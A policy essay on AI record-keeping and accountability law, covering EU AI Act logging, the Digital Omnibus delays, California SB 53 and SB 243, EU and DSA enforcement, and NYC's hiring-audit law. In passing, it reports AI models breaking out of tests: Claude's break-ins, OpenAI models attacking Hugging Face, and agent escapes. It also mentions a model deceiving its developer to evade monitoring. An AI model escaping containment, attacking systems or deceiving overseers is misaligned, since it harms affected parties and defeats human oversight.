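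For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, the article requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". An investigator could use such a log to look for people the system wrongly matched. But a log that met only this minimum could not reveal people the system missed, because it would contain no input from searches that found nothing.

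Providers, who develop the systems, must then keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them. Six months may be too short for harms that take longer to discover. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find one of Claude's break-ins during tests.

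The three articles do not require a tamper-evident log, a copy held by an outsider, or any check that the log is complete. A company could comply by keeping an ordinary file that its own engineers can edit. Elsewhere, the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter them, but this does not address a company that alters its own records. Technical standards could fill these gaps, and lawmakers gave the delay in producing them as one reason for postponing the rules.

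The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties in July. They now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. An employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 without the logs the Act requires of new ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

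### Incident reports and counts

An incident report is more useful to an investigator than a general policy because it describes a particular event. But SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, and the company decides whether an event meets the definition. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, that counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report Claude's break-ins, which injured nobody.

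The public will also see little of what developers report. The statute exempts incident reports, assessments of internal risks and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act. Confidentiality may encourage frank reporting and keep details of security flaws from attackers, but it also prevents researchers from comparing a developer's reports with its public statements. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that does not name companies.

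California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to report each year, from 1 July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from these reports on its website, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

Like a count of refusals, this figure doesn't measure how many cases the chatbot missed. A rise could mean that the detector improved, that more people used the service, or that the chatbot started showing the crisis line to people who didn't need it.

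An earlier version of the bill would have produced better evidence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Officials could have compared the first figure with the number of referrals. If an operator detected 12,000 cases and made 10,000 referrals, at least 2,000 cases went without one. The second figure would have been a direct count of a possible failure. The earlier version also required regular audits by an independent third party, who could have checked both figures.

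In a later analysis, the number of referrals replaces both figures, and the final law does not require audits. A referral would count toward the company's total even if the same conversation included a dangerous reply, a possibility the Raine case raised.

### Tests and inspections

The European Commission has some of the strongest powers to check what companies' documents claim. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT and Claude run on. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and must test their models against attack and document the results. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it can request information and access to a model for evaluation. It can also require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw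 a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that access can extend to source code and that the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. An evaluator with that access could test a filter and the model behind it separately. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", and the public may learn little from them. Christoph also describes the unit overseeing the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation to give this work at least 160 staff by 2030.

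Claude's break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models have become the first big test of these powers. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026 but may wait until January, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. So far it has only requested information, and it is assessing the replies.

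The companies may argue that the Act exempts research and that the models were still in tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad reading that could lead to court battles. If the companies win, the Commission may be unable to fine them or demand the transcripts of such tests.

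The Omnibus also added a rule that comes closer than any other here to requiring proof that a guardrail works. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" them.

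The regulation's introductory text, which guides courts but creates no duties, lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. Under this text, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider that has never measured how often its filter misses them would struggle to demonstrate that. But the regulation sets no maximum miss rate and prescribes no test, so companies and regulators still have to agree on what counts as a demonstration.

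The ban covers realistic images of adults only if they show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, so it would not cover most of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok did not ask for full nudity, so results like theirs might not establish a breach. A regulator would have to run its own tests with more explicit requests.

Only the AI Office can enforce the ban against a company that builds both the model and the product, or against AI built into a very large online platform. This should cover Grok both on X and in its own app, which avoids the gap Ofcom faces in Britain. The Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to keep data for an investigation, but such an order cannot recover conversations the company has already deleted.

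### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks. Companies must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

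To prevent conflicts of interest, the Act says an audit firm cannot have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The firm's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the firm must recommend changes, and the platform has one month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

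These audits are much stronger evidence than a company's own risk report. An auditor could object, for example, that X's risk reports did not mention Grok. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and an opinion on a year of compliance does not show whether a filter ran on a particular image.

The audits will matter more under the Omnibus, because its introductory text makes a platform's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI built into the platform. If a company leaves its chatbot out of the assessment and the auditor doesn't object, officials will have nothing on the chatbot to start from, though the AI Office can still investigate on its own initiative.

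US federal law has no equivalent for frontier AI. According to the news site Transformer, three proposals in Congress in late 2026 would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and one of them would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

### When auditors checked an audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

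The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and still comply. The posted summary covers the tool's average results, so it can't show whether the tool treated a particular applicant fairly.

Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

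Neither figure measures compliance, because the law covers only tools that replace human decisions or substantially assist them, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. When an employer has posted no audit, a visitor to its website can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has concluded that its tool isn't covered, or doesn't use such a tool. A missing audit would be easier to interpret if employers had to post a short statement of why the law doesn't apply to them.

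The city's enforcement did little to resolve the question. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

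The department relied on complaints to find violations, so the Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools. Of those calls, 75% never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department also did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it assessed possible violations.

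No court had confirmed these potential violations, and the comparison was based on posted documents, so it doesn't show whether the tools themselves discriminated. Still, differences of opinion alone can't explain the gap between one and 17. The department agreed to most of the recommendations and plans to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

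### Should the law demand verifiable records?

The main argument for compulsory records is that a person harmed by an AI system usually cannot create the evidence herself. If the company may choose what to keep, it can discard the record that would show its guardrail failed without breaking any rule. A written procedure is a poor substitute for these records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that real evidence includes the name of the reviewer, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

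Cost has been the most effective objection so far. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers justified the delay by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and a risk of significantly higher costs. But they attributed both largely to the late arrival of standards and national authorities, which is a good reason to wait until companies know what to build but a weaker one for dropping the duty.

A million text conversations of 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Most of the expense of keeping records comes from protecting them, answering requests for them and paying people to review them. This expense would burden a small company more than a large one, and the Omnibus already lets smaller firms provide simplified technical documentation.

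The privacy objection is stronger, because hackers, divorce lawyers and governments would all have reasons to want a compulsory archive of conversations. European data protection law generally requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the AI Act's six-month retention period as a baseline for setting deletion schedules, but a company still has to justify keeping data for longer. A law could reduce the problem by setting a long retention period only for guardrail verdicts and version numbers, although people who complain late would then have less evidence.

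Critics also worry that companies will collect logs nobody reads. Christoph warns that European enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but provides no useful safety information. New York's experience supports this concern, because a department that missed most of the potential problems in 32 sets of published documents would be unlikely to find a rare failure among millions of conversations.

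An unread log can still become useful once somebody has a reason to search it, as Anthropic's stored test transcripts did. The alternative is to order a company to preserve data when a problem emerges. That exposes the records of far fewer people but can't save anything the company has already deleted.

The case for compulsory records is therefore strongest for systems that can do serious harm, and weak for logging every chat on every service. Where lawmakers do require logs, they should also require companies to regularly deposit hashes of the logs with an outside party. This safeguard is cheap, but the AI Act does not require it. Checking that the logs are complete would cost more, because a regulator would need staff with time to do it.
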